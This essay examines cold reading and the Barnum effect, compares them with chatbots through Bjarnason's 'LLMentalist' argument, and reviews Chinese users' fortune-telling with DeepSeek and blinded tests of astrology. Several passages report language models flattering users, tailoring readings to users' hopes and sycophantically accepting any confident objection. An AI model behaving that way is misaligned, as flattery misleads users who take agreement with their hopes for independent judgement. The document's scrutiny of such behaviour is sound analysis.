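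In a technique Hyman calls "fishing", the reader phrases a statement as a question and waits for a reaction. If the client reacts well, the reader restates it as a fact, and if the client adds details, the reader later repeats them in different words. A prop such as the client's palm helps, because the reader can study a wrinkle while thinking of something to say and can feel the client's reactions through the hand. The reader can also claim to be short of time and ask which line to read first, so that the client reveals whether the problem concerns love, money or health.

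Clients then forget how much they revealed. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked 75% of the time. Afterwards the client insisted she hadn't said a word, and she praised the reader for telling her things she had said herself.

In this invented reading, the café owner visits a palm reader. The owner has small burns on both forearms and is wearing flat, worn shoes.

| Palm reader's words | Café owner's reaction | Where the information came from |
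|---|---|---|
| "I don't always find the right words, so think about how this applies to you. Shall I begin with love, health or work?" | "Work, please." | The owner names the topic. The reader has an excuse ready. |
| "You work with your hands, and you're on your feet too much." | Nods | Visible cues: the burns and the shoes |
| "Lately you've wondered whether you are making the right decision." | "Constantly." | Stock statement |
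| "I see a change of place, or is that only a possibility?" | "It's the second café. They want the lease signed by Friday." | Question disguised as a statement. The owner supplies the café, the lease and the deadline. |
| "Yes, two places, and very little time. Part of you has already decided." | Smiles. "I do think it could work." | The owner's own words, then a guess that fits either decision. The reaction reveals which one. |
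| "Trust that feeling. People love what you've built." | Thanks the reader and pays | The owner's stated wish, with a compliment |

The owner may later tell a friend that the palm reader knew about the second café and the Friday deadline, though both came from the owner.

This shows a weakness in using the likelihood ratio to measure insight. The remark about two places and very little time would fit few other clients, so it would have a high ratio, and the owner could easily pick it out from decoys. But it is worthless as advice because the owner already knew it. An evaluation therefore has to separate what an adviser adds from what the adviser repeats. The earlier answer about selling 300 drinks a day also used the owner's figures, but it combined them into a conclusion the owner may not have reached.

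Clients can find meaning even in random replies. Hyman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who told people they were trying out an alternative to therapy. Each person explained a serious problem and then asked a counsellor in the next room yes-or-no questions. The counsellor was an experimenter who took the answers from a table of random numbers. The typical participant was nevertheless sure that the counsellor understood the problem and was giving sound advice.

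Hyman also compared cold reading with an early chatbot, Joseph Weizenbaum's Doctor. This version of ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here?" When a sentence matched none of its patterns, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier topic. Hyman called it "a primitive cold reader" and noted that people became emotionally involved even when they knew how simple the program was.

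### Bjarnason's argument about modern chatbots

The web developer Baldur Bjarnason applied the same comparison to large language models in *The LLMentalist Effect*, an essay that he published on softwarecrisis.dev in July 2023. His argument has six premises:

1. The audience selects itself. Sceptics avoid psychics, and people who doubt AI avoid chatbots, so the keenest users are already inclined to believe.
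2. Publicity sets the scene. Psychics warn that the spirits may be hard to hear. AI companies warn of "hallucinations" and say that it is early days, which gives users an excuse for each failure.
3. The user's prompt supplies the context. Many users take an answer and leave, but some start a conversation and get drawn in.
4. A language model produces a statistically likely continuation of the prompt. Its answers therefore sound specific but are generic.
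5. Training on human feedback makes this worse. The raters are low-paid and rarely have the time or knowledge to check facts, so they reward tone and style. This teaches the model to produce Barnum statements and the psychic's other tricks.
6. The user does the work of making the answers fit, and becomes more convinced as the conversation goes on.

Bjarnason concluded that the intelligence is in the user's mind and that the model's reasoning is an illusion. In *'The LLMentalist Effect', and other links*, he wrote that chatbots are about as intelligent as a random number generator. He thought the companies had unintentionally adopted the psychic's method and fooled themselves with it, much as Hyman had with palmistry. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, called Bjarnason's essay a "fantastic analysis" a year after it appeared.

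The premise that chatbot users are self-selected was reasonable for early enthusiasts, but it doesn't hold for people whose jobs require them to use chatbots. Bjarnason (2026), in *Have I hardened against LLMs?*, accepts that many people aren't in a position to refuse the technology.

The fourth premise confuses two meanings of "likely". One of Bjarnason's examples of a psychic's guess is that the client has, or used to have, a scar on the left leg or knee. That guess is likely to be right because such scars are common. A language model's answer is likely to follow the particular text it was given. If that text contains a café's accounts and a draft lease, the likely continuation may concern only that café. The likely continuation of "17 × 23 =" is 391, which is both specific and correct.

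The fifth premise is plausible, and researchers have since measured how often models praise their users. But Bjarnason offered no measurements of what raters reward. Raters who can't check facts might also reward made-up claims that are stated confidently, and these can be specific.

The conclusion that there is no reasoning behind the answers has turned out to be wrong. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, with proofs in ordinary language that human experts graded. By 2026 AI systems were also finding proofs that were new to mathematicians, who could verify those as well. Checking a proof doesn't depend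 on whether anyone is impressed by it, and random answers like those that satisfied Garfinkel's participants would fail the check.

Bjarnason was writing about the much weaker chatbots of 2023, but the models of 2026 also produce likely continuations of text. If that fact ruled out reasoning, it would rule it out for both. In May 2026, Bjarnason wrote that his views on the technology were roughly the same as before.

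The essay offered only two explanations for why chatbots seem intelligent: either the industry had accidentally invented a new kind of mind, or users were imagining the intelligence. It left out the possibility that a model can solve hard problems and its users can still misjudge it. Freethought Blogs' *A psychic's con* (2025) criticised the essay for opening with statements that seemed designed to close off some lines of enquiry.

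### Why feeling understood is poor evidence

Even if some models do understand problems, a user's feeling of being understood is poor evidence of insight. Garfinkel's participants had that feeling about random answers, so people can't use it to tell a model that understands a problem from one that doesn't.

Bjarnason later moved closer to this claim but still overstated it, arguing in *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do* that it is "next to impossible" for individuals to judge chatbots by experimenting on themselves. People can check some answers. The café owner can compare a break-even figure with the accounts, and a programmer can run the code. The difficulty is with answers that users can judge only by whether they sound right.

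In 2024, it became popular to ask ChatGPT to use all its past interactions with a user to tell them something they might not know about themselves. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, reports trying this and being praised for blending efficiency with creativity and for "a natural ability" to create robust and resourceful tools. ChatGPT had a handful of stored notes that mentioned some open-source projects, a Mac, and public speaking and consulting, but it had no record of how Willison worked.

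The answer named two of the projects, so Willison could probably have picked it out from answers to other people. But the project names came from the notes, and the praise would have suited almost any programmer with a few projects. Willison recommends reading the stored notes before using such a prompt. When Willison read them, the illusion disappeared immediately. Reading the notes amounts to filling in the right-hand column of the palm reader's table. Chatbot users can do this more easily than a palm reader's clients because they can look up what they typed.

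### Fortune-telling with language models in China

The clearest recent observations of people using chatbots this way come from China, where many young people ask language models to tell their fortunes. They often use DeepSeek, a free Chinese model that became popular in early 2025. They commonly ask for a Bazi reading, which starts from a chart of the year, month, day and hour of the person's birth.

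Three studies describe how people use chatbots for fortune-telling. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Divination by Prompt*, collected posts and comments from the social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English). Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, used posts from Xiaohongshu and the larger platform Weibo, and watched 20 people try a reading. Ling, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It*, interviewed users and followed their online communities for three weeks.

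| | Li and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Ling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online material | 232 posts and 23,340 comments | 1,045 posts | 1,842 posts and other interactions |
| Interviews | 26 users and 6 professional diviners | 20 users | 22 users |
| Method of analysis | A DeepSeek model sorted the material; two people had coded a sample of 224 comments to check it | Two researchers sorted the posts by hand | Three researchers looked for recurring themes |
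| Views on accuracy | 43% expressed belief, 18% disbelief, 39% neither | 28% trusting, 36% sceptical, 6% distrustful, the rest unclear | No percentage |

Among the posts and comments in the first study that took a side, 71% expressed belief. Lin and colleagues found less trust. In their sample, 61% of the posts were positive about the practice, but fewer than half as many expressed trust in it. Many people evidently enjoyed a reading or joked about it without believing it, so a company that treated positive posts as judgments of accuracy would overestimate how many people trusted the readings.

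Some of the reported hits are easy to explain. One commenter found it scary that DeepSeek had "predicted" their father's heart disease, which is a common illness. An interviewee called DeepSeek's tarot readings incredibly accurate because they had almost always matched whether her boyfriend got a traffic ticket. Sometimes the answer was that the police might have spotted him but been too lazy to write one, which fits any day without a ticket. Other hits are harder to dismiss, such as a commenter's claim that the model correctly identified a change of school in fourth grade. A researcher would need the full conversation to judge that claim, including what the user typed and every other event the model suggested.

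Many complaints were about the Bazi chart itself, which DeepSeek often calculated wrongly. Users who noticed tended to blame the model and still believe in Bazi. One warned that the errors would mislead people who didn't know enough to spot them. If so, some satisfied users had readings based on the wrong chart, which accidentally repeats Hyman's reversed palm readings. Nobody counted these users, so the studies can't show whether people with correct charts were more satisfied.

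### Why posts overstate the hits

Li and colleagues warn against treating the 43% as typical of the public. The sample came from a search for "DeepSeek" and *Xuanxue*, internet slang for mystical practices, and people who find fortune-telling silly rarely comment on it. Users also have more reason to post about an astonishingly accurate reading than about a dull or mistaken one. The platform then recommends the posts that attract the most attention, and new users arrive with higher expectations.

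Suppose 10,000 people ask whether they will get a job offer this month, the model tells all of them yes, and 2,000 do. The prediction contains no information, because everybody received the same one. If one in ten people post about a hit and one in a hundred post about a miss, the public will see 200 hits and 80 misses. The prediction was right 20% of the time, but it will seem to have been right 71% of the time. Among the real comments that took a side, the share of believers happens to be the same, so those comments are compatible with a very poor record. They are also compatible with a better one, if people post about their misses more often than in this example.

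Some people don't complain when a prediction fails. Hyman retells Freud's story of a woman whose fortune-teller had predicted she would have twins. She never had children, but years later she still spoke very highly of the fortune-teller. Freud thought the prediction had pleased her because she had badly wanted children at the time. In the Chinese posts, users often blamed a failure on a badly written prompt rather than on the method.

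The totals are also biased in the other direction, toward disbelief. Professional diviners posted comments calling DeepSeek useless and recommending a human master, often to advertise themselves. Li and colleagues counted these comments, so some of the 18% who expressed disbelief had a financial reason to do so.

The other samples have similar problems. Lin and colleagues took the top 200 Xiaohongshu results for each search, and the posts in their final sample averaged 620 likes. They invited 67 post writers to be interviewed, and seven accepted. Samples like these are good evidence that people do things such as share prompts or compare models, and of the reasons they give. They can't show how often readings succeed, because nobody recorded the readings that users never mentioned.

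### Asking again until the answer fits

Interviews better reveal what users do before they are satisfied. A 52-year-old business owner told Ling and colleagues that when a reading was disappointing, "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it." Another user recalculated when a reading differed even slightly from what she wanted, and a third repeated a question until the answer felt right.

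This habit destroys information even if the readings contain some. In the café example, 60% of the right people and 10% of the wrong people accept the informed line. Suppose each new reading has the same independent chance of acceptance. After five tries, 99% of the right people and 41% of the wrong people will have found one they accept, so the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 2.4. After 20 tries it is about 1.1. A company that recorded only each user's reaction to the last answer would find almost all of them satisfied.

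Other users tested the model by repeating questions. Li and colleagues quote people who became sceptical after entering the same birth details twice and getting different answers. They had good reason, because contradictory readings of the same chart can't both be right. Agreement between models is weaker evidence. One user trusted a career forecast because DeepSeek, Gemini and a third model broadly agreed on it, but models that have learned the same Bazi rules could agree without being able to predict a career. Another user pasted Gemini's criticisms into DeepSeek, which then accepted them. The user took this as a sign that Gemini was more knowledgeable, although a sycophantic model might have accepted any confident objection.

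Users noticed vagueness and flattery. In the live trials, 17 of the 20 participants observed that the model adapted its answers to their tone and expectations, for example by complimenting them or describing setbacks that would soon turn around. Seven interviewees found results vague or too general to act on. The researchers had asked about the answers' strengths and shortcomings, so this agrees with the earlier evidence that people can recognise generic text when a question draws their attention to it. Two participants expected or welcomed the flattery because it gave them confidence, while two others said that a neutral tone would make the readings more credible.

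Some of the people Ling and colleagues interviewed had the opposite impression. One thought AI was more genuine than a human fortune-teller because the user's expectations didn't influence it. People who believe this may be especially easy to mislead, since they will mistake the AI's agreement with their hopes for an independent opinion.

### Effects on decisions

Most users said that the readings had little influence on important choices. Ling and colleagues found that people who wanted entertainment or comfort readily accepted the readings, while those facing major decisions were cautious. One student preparing for an entrance exam told Li and colleagues that the readings were a psychological crutch and that she didn't believe in them. But these are self-reports, and few people would want to tell an interviewer that they let a chatbot make their important decisions.

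Lin and colleagues conclude that readings affected the timing of decisions more than their direction. One interviewee postponed a competition and another suspended investments. A third had been strongly considering resigning but stayed after being advised not to quit in 2025. That last case seems to involve more than timing, though the advice matched worries the interviewee already had, so they might have stayed anyway. Users also gave vague advice a practical meaning. One turned a warning to look after their kidneys into a probably sensible plan to stay up late less often.

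In the live trials, 17 participants rated their confidence about something in their future, such as success in losing weight, from 0 to 100 before and after the reading. Five didn't change their rating. Lin and colleagues report an average change of 9.53 points for the other 12, but they also report a smallest change of 0, which is impossible if all 12 changed. If the ratings were whole numbers, the average must cover all 17 participants, because a total change of 162 points divided by 17 gives 9.53, and no whole number divided by 12 does. The 12 would then have changed their ratings by 13.5 points on average.

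That is a noticeable shift, but the reading may not have caused it. The participants had also talked about the problem and thought aloud, which could have changed their confidence on its own. To measure the effect of the reading, the researchers would have needed a second group that did the same thinking without a reading. To find out whether the birth chart added anything, they would also have needed to give some participants a reading for somebody else's date of birth.

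## Blinded tests of astrology

Researchers who test astrology have often given people a reading for somebody else's date of birth, a comparison that the Chinese studies lacked. An astrologer describes a person by interpreting their birth chart, a map of the sun, moon and planets at the time and place of their birth. If birth charts contain information about people, a reading of the right chart should fit a person better than a reading of a wrong one.

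People readily accept wrong ones. Michel Gauquelin, a French researcher, sent a mass murderer's horoscope to 150 people and told each of them that it was theirs alone. According to Astronomy Notes, more than 90% said they could see themselves in it. Geoffrey Dean, an Australian researcher and former professional astrologer, took the readings of 22 people and replaced the phrases with their opposites. Kurtz and Fraknoi (1989), in *Belief in the Stars is not a Good Sign*, report that all 22 said the reversed readings applied to them. (Astronomy Notes gives the figure as 95%.)

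People may be reasonable to agree with a Barnum sketch, because most of it may be true. It is harder to defend agreeing with a reversed reading, which should be wrong if the original was right. But Dean's result doesn't show that people accept reversed readings as readily as correct ones. Poškus found that students rated inverted profiles lower than real ones, a comparison that was possible only because some students had received real profiles.

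Astrologers themselves tell stories of successful readings from the wrong chart. Dean and Kelly (2003), in *Is Astrology Relevant to Consciousness and Psi?*, quote a British astrologer who said that some of the best readings had been with wrong charts, and they conclude that any chart will do. McRitchie (2016), defending astrology in *Clearing the Logjam in Astrological Research*, replies that anecdotes can't establish this and suggests that a more reliable test would let people compare a wrong reading with their own. That is a fair request, and researchers have run many such tests.

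### How a matching test works

In a matching test, a judge has to tell the text that belongs to a person from decoys. According to the website Astrology and Science, clients may identify with their reading, but the question is "can they pick their own reading out of several?"

Suppose the café owner receives three astrological readings and has to pick the one based on the owner's own chart. If all three contain the line "you value security", the owner will agree with it each time, but it won't help identify the right reading. If everything in the readings fits everyone, the owner can only guess, with a one in three chance of being right.

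The lines from the earlier likelihood-ratio example show the effect. Suppose the judge reads one line written for them and two written for other people, decides separately whether to accept each, and then picks at random from the accepted ones. If the judge accepts none, they pick at random from all three.

| Line | Right people who accept | Wrong people who accept | Judges who pick the right text out of three |
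|---|---|---|---|
| General | 95% | 95% | 33% |
| Specific and informed | 60% | 10% | 65% |
| Specific but guessed | 5% | 5% | 33% |

For the informed line, 48.6% of judges accept only the right text (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9). Another 5.6% accept the right text along with one or both decoys and pick the right one by luck, and 10.8% accept none of the texts and guess correctly. The general line had the highest acceptance rate, but in this test it ties with the random guess.

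Flattery can still distort the result if the genuine text is more flattering than the decoys. Researchers usually solve this by using other participants' real readings as decoys. Each reading is then the right answer for one person and a decoy for others, so a flattering reading appeals to other participants as well as to the person it was written for.

The test must also be double-blind, so that the judges can't learn the answer from the people running it. Neither group knows which text is genuine until the judges have chosen. Hyman's reversed palm readings were not double-blind.

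### When people can't recognise themselves

The best-known matching test of astrology is *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983), which *Nature* published in 1985. Three respected astrologers advised on the design and predicted that volunteers would pick their own reading out of three at least half the time. Volunteers who guessed would be right a third of the time.

Carlson wanted enough volunteers to tell these two rates apart. If 128 people guessed, they would make 42.7 correct choices on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of 5.3. The astrologers predicted 64, which is four standard deviations higher. Many volunteers dropped out, and only 83 completed this part.

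A control group of 94 people received the same sets of readings, none of which was about them. Each was paired with a volunteer who had the same sun sign (the zodiac sign the sun was in when they were born), and counted as correct if they chose that volunteer's reading. This controlled for people choosing a reading because it matched what they had heard about their sign. Many people know that Leos are supposed to be proud, so a Leo might choose the proudest-sounding reading, but a Leo in the control group would do the same.

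Carlson also gave volunteers three results from the California Psychological Inventory and asked them to pick out their own. This was a positive control, which checks whether a test can detect information that is known to be there.

| Text | Volunteers who chose their own | Control group, choosing the same text | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrologer's reading | 28 of 83 (34%) | 42 of 94 (45%) | 33% |
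| Personality test result | 25 of 56 (45%) | 21 of 50 (42%) | 33% |

The volunteers picked their own astrological reading about as often as they would have by guessing. The control group's 45% is odd, but Carlson attributed it to chance because it fell short of the study's preset threshold of 2.5 standard deviations.

The bottom row shows that volunteers chose their own personality test result hardly more often than strangers chose it, which makes the top row impossible to interpret. If people can't recognise a description based on their own answers to 480 questions, they might also fail to recognise an accurate astrological reading. Carlson therefore drew no conclusion about astrology from this part of the experiment.

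The volunteers may have failed because the results came as a graph of 18 scores, which was hard to compare with how they saw themselves. Some may also have avoided a profile that was accurate but unpleasant. The sample was also so small that the true success rate could have been as high as 57%. At Carlson's request, the psychologist who wrote the inventory looked for earlier experiments showing that people can recognise accurate descriptions of themselves, but found none. However, Greene, Harris and Macon had reported in 1979 that older students could do it, at least when the decoys were inverted profiles.

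Carlson also asked volunteers to judge each section of a reading separately, such as those on relationships and career. In the first responses, they had ranked nearly every section of their favourite reading first. This suggested that they had chosen a reading overall and then marked its parts to match, so Carlson discarded these judgements. Asking for more detailed ratings doesn't help if one general impression produces all of them.

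Wyman and Vyse (2008), in *Science versus the stars*, ran a similar test with 52 college students. Each student received a true and a bogus personality summary from an established questionnaire, the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, and a true and a bogus computer-generated astrological summary. The students identified their true questionnaire summaries more often than chance, but not their astrological ones. This result is much more informative than Carlson's because these students, unlike his, had shown that they could recognise a true description of themselves.

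Wyman and Vyse found a Barnum effect for both kinds of summary when the students rated them for accuracy. Those ratings alone could have led someone to conclude that astrology worked.

The positive control, a summary of each student's questionnaire answers, largely repeats what the students had just said about themselves. It shows that they can recognise themselves, but not that the questionnaire has any deeper insight. The test was also too small to rule out a slight effect of the birth chart. With 52 students choosing between two texts, about 33 would have to choose correctly to distinguish the result from chance. If astrology raised the success rate only from 50% to 55%, a test of this size would miss the effect about six times out of seven.

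### Leaked cues

In a matching test, a judge can also match a text with the right chart without any astrology if the text gives away the person's birth date. Carlson therefore told the astrologers not to mention a person's age or the positions of the planets in their readings. Otherwise, a volunteer who knew that they had "Aries ascending" could have looked for those words.

People who know their sun sign can also reveal it less obviously, through how they describe themselves. Startup (1984) pooled most of the existing studies of sun signs and extraversion and found that people born under supposedly outgoing signs described themselves as more outgoing. This seemed to be because people who had learnt what their sign was supposed to be like came to see themselves that way. Dean and Kelly report that the link disappeared in later studies of people who knew nothing about astrology. An astrologer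 who matches charts to self-descriptions could therefore score above chance because the people described knew their signs' supposed traits.

Age is another cue, since a birth chart shows when someone was born. In one of Dean's experiments, 45 astrologers used birth charts to judge whether people with extreme scores on extraversion or emotional instability were at the high or the low end. According to Dean and Kelly, they were right about 50.5% of the time. Simply calling everyone over 35 calm and reserved would have been right about 57% of the time, because both traits decline slightly with age. Astrologers who guessed from age alone could therefore have produced what looked like a modest success for astrology.

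Leaked cues are one reason to be careful with the most striking positive result. In *Self Selection of Astrologically Derived Personality*, Marbell, Novak and colleagues (1986) asked 24 women who worked in offices to pick their own astrological profile out of three. The monitors disqualified nine of them, for reasons such as incorrect birth data or filling in the test at their desks during work. Twelve of the remaining 15 chose their own profile, which would happen by luck about three times in 10,000. The result was also significant for all 24 women, so it didn't depend on the exclusions.

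However, the women were between 31 and 55 years old. If the three women in a set differed much in age, the astrologers could have unintentionally written profiles that suited each woman's age, and the women could have used this to recognize their own. One of the disqualified women also chose the profile meant for her, although the astrologers had written it from the wrong birth data. This proves little, because a guesser would do the same a third of the time, but it shows that a woman could choose the intended profile without correct birth data.

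Marbell and colleagues designed their study more carefully than most and had sceptics and astrologers review the design in advance. Their result deserved to be tested again in a larger study with women of the same age. Dean and Kelly pooled ten studies, with nearly 300 participants, that had reliably removed giveaway cues such as sun-sign descriptions. The participants did no better than chance at picking their own reading.

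### Asking astrologers to do the matching

Using astrologers as judges avoids the problem that ordinary people may not know themselves well enough. In the second part of Carlson's experiment, astrologers received a person's birth chart and three sets of personality test results, and had to choose the set that belonged to that person. The advisers again predicted that the astrologers would choose correctly at least 50% of the time. The astrologers were right 40 times out of 116, or 34%, which is about what guessing would produce and 3.3 standard deviations below the prediction. Carlson concluded that the experiment clearly refuted astrology.

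McGrew and McFall (1990), in *A Scientific Inquiry Into the Validity of Astrology*, thought this conclusion was premature. The volunteers hadn't been able to recognize their own results on the same kind of personality test, so the astrologers might have failed for the same reason. This objection isn't decisive, because the astrologers knew the test and had a guide to interpreting it, while the volunteers had only a summary of what the scores meant. But Carlson didn't include a positive control for the astrologers, such as asking them to match the test results to descriptions written by people's close friends. If they had succeeded with the descriptions and failed with the charts, the charts would probably have been the problem.

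Ertel (2009), in *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson’s Renowned Astrology Tests*, found a different fault. Carlson had planned to check how often the right result was the astrologers' first or second choice, but argued from the third choices instead. When Ertel made the planned calculation, the right result came first or second 86 times, compared with 77.3 expected by chance. Guessers would do at least that well about 5% of the time (p = .054). The astrologers had also rated how well each result fitted the chart, from 1 to 10, and higher-rated results were slightly more likely to be correct (p = .04).

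Ertel was right to make the calculation, and he claimed only that it made Carlson's verdict untenable, not that it verified astrology. It's still weak evidence for astrology, because nearly all of the excess came from second choices. First choices were right about as often as guesses, although skilled astrologers should have done best with the result they thought most likely. Of the 19 results that the astrologers rated 9 or 10, only five were correct, which is below the third expected from guessing.

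The two p-values are also weaker support than they seem, because they come from the same astrologers judging the same charts. The astrologers gave their ratings just before ranking the results, so the second calculation doesn't replicate the first as a new experiment would. Neither result accounts for why the astrologers fell so far short of the 50% that their own advisers had called a minimum.

Ertel's more useful criticism concerns the decoys, which Carlson chose at random. One astrologer withdrew after noticing that the three results were often quite similar. If two of the three are nearly identical, even an expert can only guess between them. A test designer can avoid this by choosing decoys that differ from the genuine text in relevant ways without giving the answer away.

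McGrew and McFall dealt with the problem of unfamiliar personality tests by asking the Indiana Federation of Astrologers what information it wanted. The federation first drew up McGrew's horoscope to check that the researcher was sincere. It then proposed 61 questions, on subjects from pet peeves to the dates of deaths in the family, and asked for photographs so that the astrologers could judge each person's "astrological body type". The researchers supplied all of this, plus the results of two personality tests, for 23 people. They chose people aged 30 or 31 to keep the astrologers from matching faces to birth dates. To test this precaution, they had ten students try to rank the photographs by age, and the typical student put nobody in the right place.

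Six experienced astrologers then each tried to match the 23 files to the 23 charts. Someone guessing would get one match right on average, because each match has a 1 in 23 chance of being correct, and would get four or more right only about 2% of the time. The astrologers got between zero and three right, with a median of one. A psychology student with no training in astrology got three right, as many as the best astrologer.

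In *The Astrotest*, the Dutch researcher Rob Nanninga (1996) describes a similar test with more astrologers. He offered 5,000 guilders to anyone who could match seven charts to seven people, which a guesser had a 1 in 5,040 chance of doing. The astrologers supplied the questions, and Nanninga replaced four people because a five-minute error in their recorded birth time would have changed an important part of their charts. Of the 44 astrologers who finished, half got no matches right and the best got three. They averaged 0.75 correct matches, compared with one expected from guessing.

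McRitchie argues that the odds in these two tests misled the astrologers, and puts the chance of matching all seven charts correctly at less than one in a billion. The correct figure is 1 in 5,040. The astrologers also didn't need a perfect score, because an average of two correct matches out of seven would have been strong evidence for astrology.

### A test of 152 astrologers

*Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* (Greenberg and Ferretti, 2024), published by the research organisation Clearer Thinking, reports the largest of these experiments. Astrologers had criticised the organisation's earlier study for considering only sun signs, so six astrologers helped design a test using whole charts.

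Participants received about 50 pieces of information on each of 12 people, including a short life story and a description of the person's childhood home. They then tried to pick that person's birth chart from a set of five. The four decoys had the same birth year as the real chart, so participants couldn't use the person's age to identify it. To make the charts easier to distinguish, no two had the same sun or moon sign, and all the birth dates were at least 21 days apart.

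The main analysis included 152 people who had some experience of astrology and who, after reading how the test worked, expected to beat chance. Someone guessing would get 2.4 of the 12 questions right on average. The participants averaged 2.49, and the data were compatible with averages from 2.29 to 2.70 (the 95% confidence interval).

| Questions right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
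| Astrologers | 8 | 31 | 35 | 43 | 26 | 9 | 0 |
| Expected among 152 guessers | 10.4 | 31.3 | 43.1 | 35.9 | 20.2 | 8.1 | 2.9 |

The last column is a good check for a few talented people hidden in an average group. The chance that a guesser gets exactly k questions right is

P(k) = C(12, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(12−k)

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 12. Adding up the results from 6 to 12 gives about 1.9%, so about three of 152 guessers should get six or more right. None of the astrologers did. That is slightly unlucky, but a group of 152 guessers would have the same result about 5% of the time. If just five of the astrologers had been able to pick the right chart half the time, the chance that none of those five reached six would have been less than 1%.

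The astrologers chose the right chart 20.8% of the time and each decoy 19.8% of the time on average, so the likelihood ratio is 1.05. Even at the top of the confidence interval, it would be only about 1.16. An astrologer's choice of a chart as yours therefore barely changes the odds that it is.

Greenberg and Ferretti's result most favorable to astrology came from an analysis that someone requested after seeing the data. It included only the 17 participants the researchers could verify as professionals, who averaged 3.29 correct answers, or 27%. Guessers would do that well only 0.3% of the time. The researchers warn that some group will stand out by luck if people divide the data in enough ways. The 29 participants with experience of Hellenistic astrology also seemed to beat chance until the researchers corrected for testing 20 kinds of astrology.

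The professionals' result is worth following up, but it has other possible explanations. All 17 judged the same 12 people, so one or two people who happened to fit their charts could have raised many scores at once. The five charts also always had different sun signs, so any of the 12 who described themselves the way their sign is supposed to behave would have given the professionals a clue. The six professionals with the strongest credentials, such as having written a book on astrology, averaged only 2.83. Greenberg and Ferretti recommend a new test with more people to identify and only verified professionals as judges.

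Greenberg and Ferretti's study, like McGrew and McFall's and Nanninga's, lacked a positive control. This is an important gap, because without one the studies don't show that anyone could have matched the life stories to anything. Greenberg and Ferretti point out that most of the astrologers still thought they had done well after finishing, and so must have considered the information sufficient. That is good evidence that the astrologers accepted the test as fair, but it doesn't do much to show that the task was possible, because they were badly wrong about how well they were doing.

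### Confidence and agreement

Astrologers expected to do far better than they did in every test that asked them to match charts to people.

| Test | What the astrologers expected | Guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson, 116 charts | At least 58 right (the advisers' prediction) | 38.7 | 40 |
| McGrew and McFall, 23 charts | 73.5% average confidence in each match, or about 17 right | 1 | Median of 1 |
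| Nanninga, 7 charts | All 7 right, according to half of those who gave a prediction | 1 | Average of 0.75 |
| Greenberg and Ferretti, 12 questions | 6.4 to 10.4 right, depending on experience | 2.4 | Average of 2.49 |

More experienced participants were more confident but no more accurate. In Greenberg and Ferretti's test, people with a little experience thought afterwards that they had answered 5.0 questions correctly on average, but they had answered 2.3. The five who called themselves world-class experts thought they had answered 10.2 correctly, but had answered 2.2. McGrew and McFall's astrologers were also not significantly more confident when they were right, averaging 76% confidence in their correct matches and 73% in their wrong ones.

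The astrologers probably believed in their own skill. All six of McGrew and McFall's astrologers had earned money counselling clients, and at least half of Nanninga's had analysed more than a hundred charts. If their clients usually agreed with their readings, they would probably have agreed about as often with readings based on the wrong charts. For some of the astrologers, a matching test may have been the first time anyone had checked their readings against the right answers.

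Researchers can also check whether astrologers agree with one another, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. Even if people lie about themselves in a questionnaire, astrologers who share a method should be misled in the same way. In Greenberg and Ferretti's test, two astrologers with similar experience chose the same chart between 21% and 28% of the time, compared with 20% for guessers. The 28% came from the five self-described world-class experts. In McGrew and McFall's test, two astrologers agreed on an average of 1.4 matches out of 23, while two guessers would agree on an average of one. In Nanninga's test, no more than 12 of the 44 astrologers matched the same chart to the same person.

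Agreement among the astrologers wouldn't have shown that they were right, since people can share a false theory. Of the 22 astrologers who answered Nanninga's follow-up questions, nine suspected that the seven people had not told the truth, and nine were surprised at how little the astrologers agreed with one another. Untruthful answers might explain the low scores, but they don't easily explain the disagreement, because every astrologer had received the same answers.

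McGrew and McFall suggest that this happens because a birth chart contains hundreds of indications, many of them contradictory, and the astrologer decides which to emphasise. The chart can therefore support almost any description of a person. As a whole, it resembles an elastic statement, even if each astrologer's reading of it sounds definite.

### Whether matching suits astrology

McRitchie mainly objects that matching tests measure the wrong skill in the wrong people. In a normal consultation, the astrologer interprets the chart and the client judges the description. The tests by McGrew and McFall and by Nanninga reversed these roles by having clients describe themselves and astrologers judge the descriptions. People often see themselves too favourably, so the astrologers may have been comparing accurate charts with flattering self-descriptions.

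This is a reasonable criticism of those two studies, and it applies to Greenberg and Ferretti's as well. But Wyman and Vyse had students read and judge the astrological descriptions, as clients usually do, and the students still couldn't tell which one was theirs. Self-flattery also can't fully explain the results when astrologers did the judging. It would make their task harder, but people's accounts of their education, jobs and family would still contain plenty of facts.

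Dean and Kelly also pooled more than 40 studies in which a total of nearly 700 astrologers matched charts to people. The average result was equivalent to being right about 52.5% of the time when guessing gives 50%, which was not significantly better than chance. Dean and Kelly think even this small excess probably exists because researchers are less likely to publish negative results.

McRitchie objects that pooling studies can't correct the errors in badly designed ones. *Dr Geoffrey Dean & Research Sceptical of Astrology*, a page on an astrology website, criticizes a later version of Dean's analysis for mixing Western astrology with a large test of Indian astrologers. Both objections limit what the average can show about any particular kind of astrology. They do little to weaken the individual tests, several of which used only Western charts and had astrologers' approval in advance.

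Some astrologers object that astrology works only in a real consultation. Seven of the astrologers who replied to Nanninga concluded this after the test. Others believe that reading a chart requires an intuition that disappears when a scientist interferes. Nanninga writes that an increasing number restrict themselves to statements about hidden potential or unconscious motives, which may be correct even if the client disagrees. A matching test cannot check a statement that would count as correct for every client.

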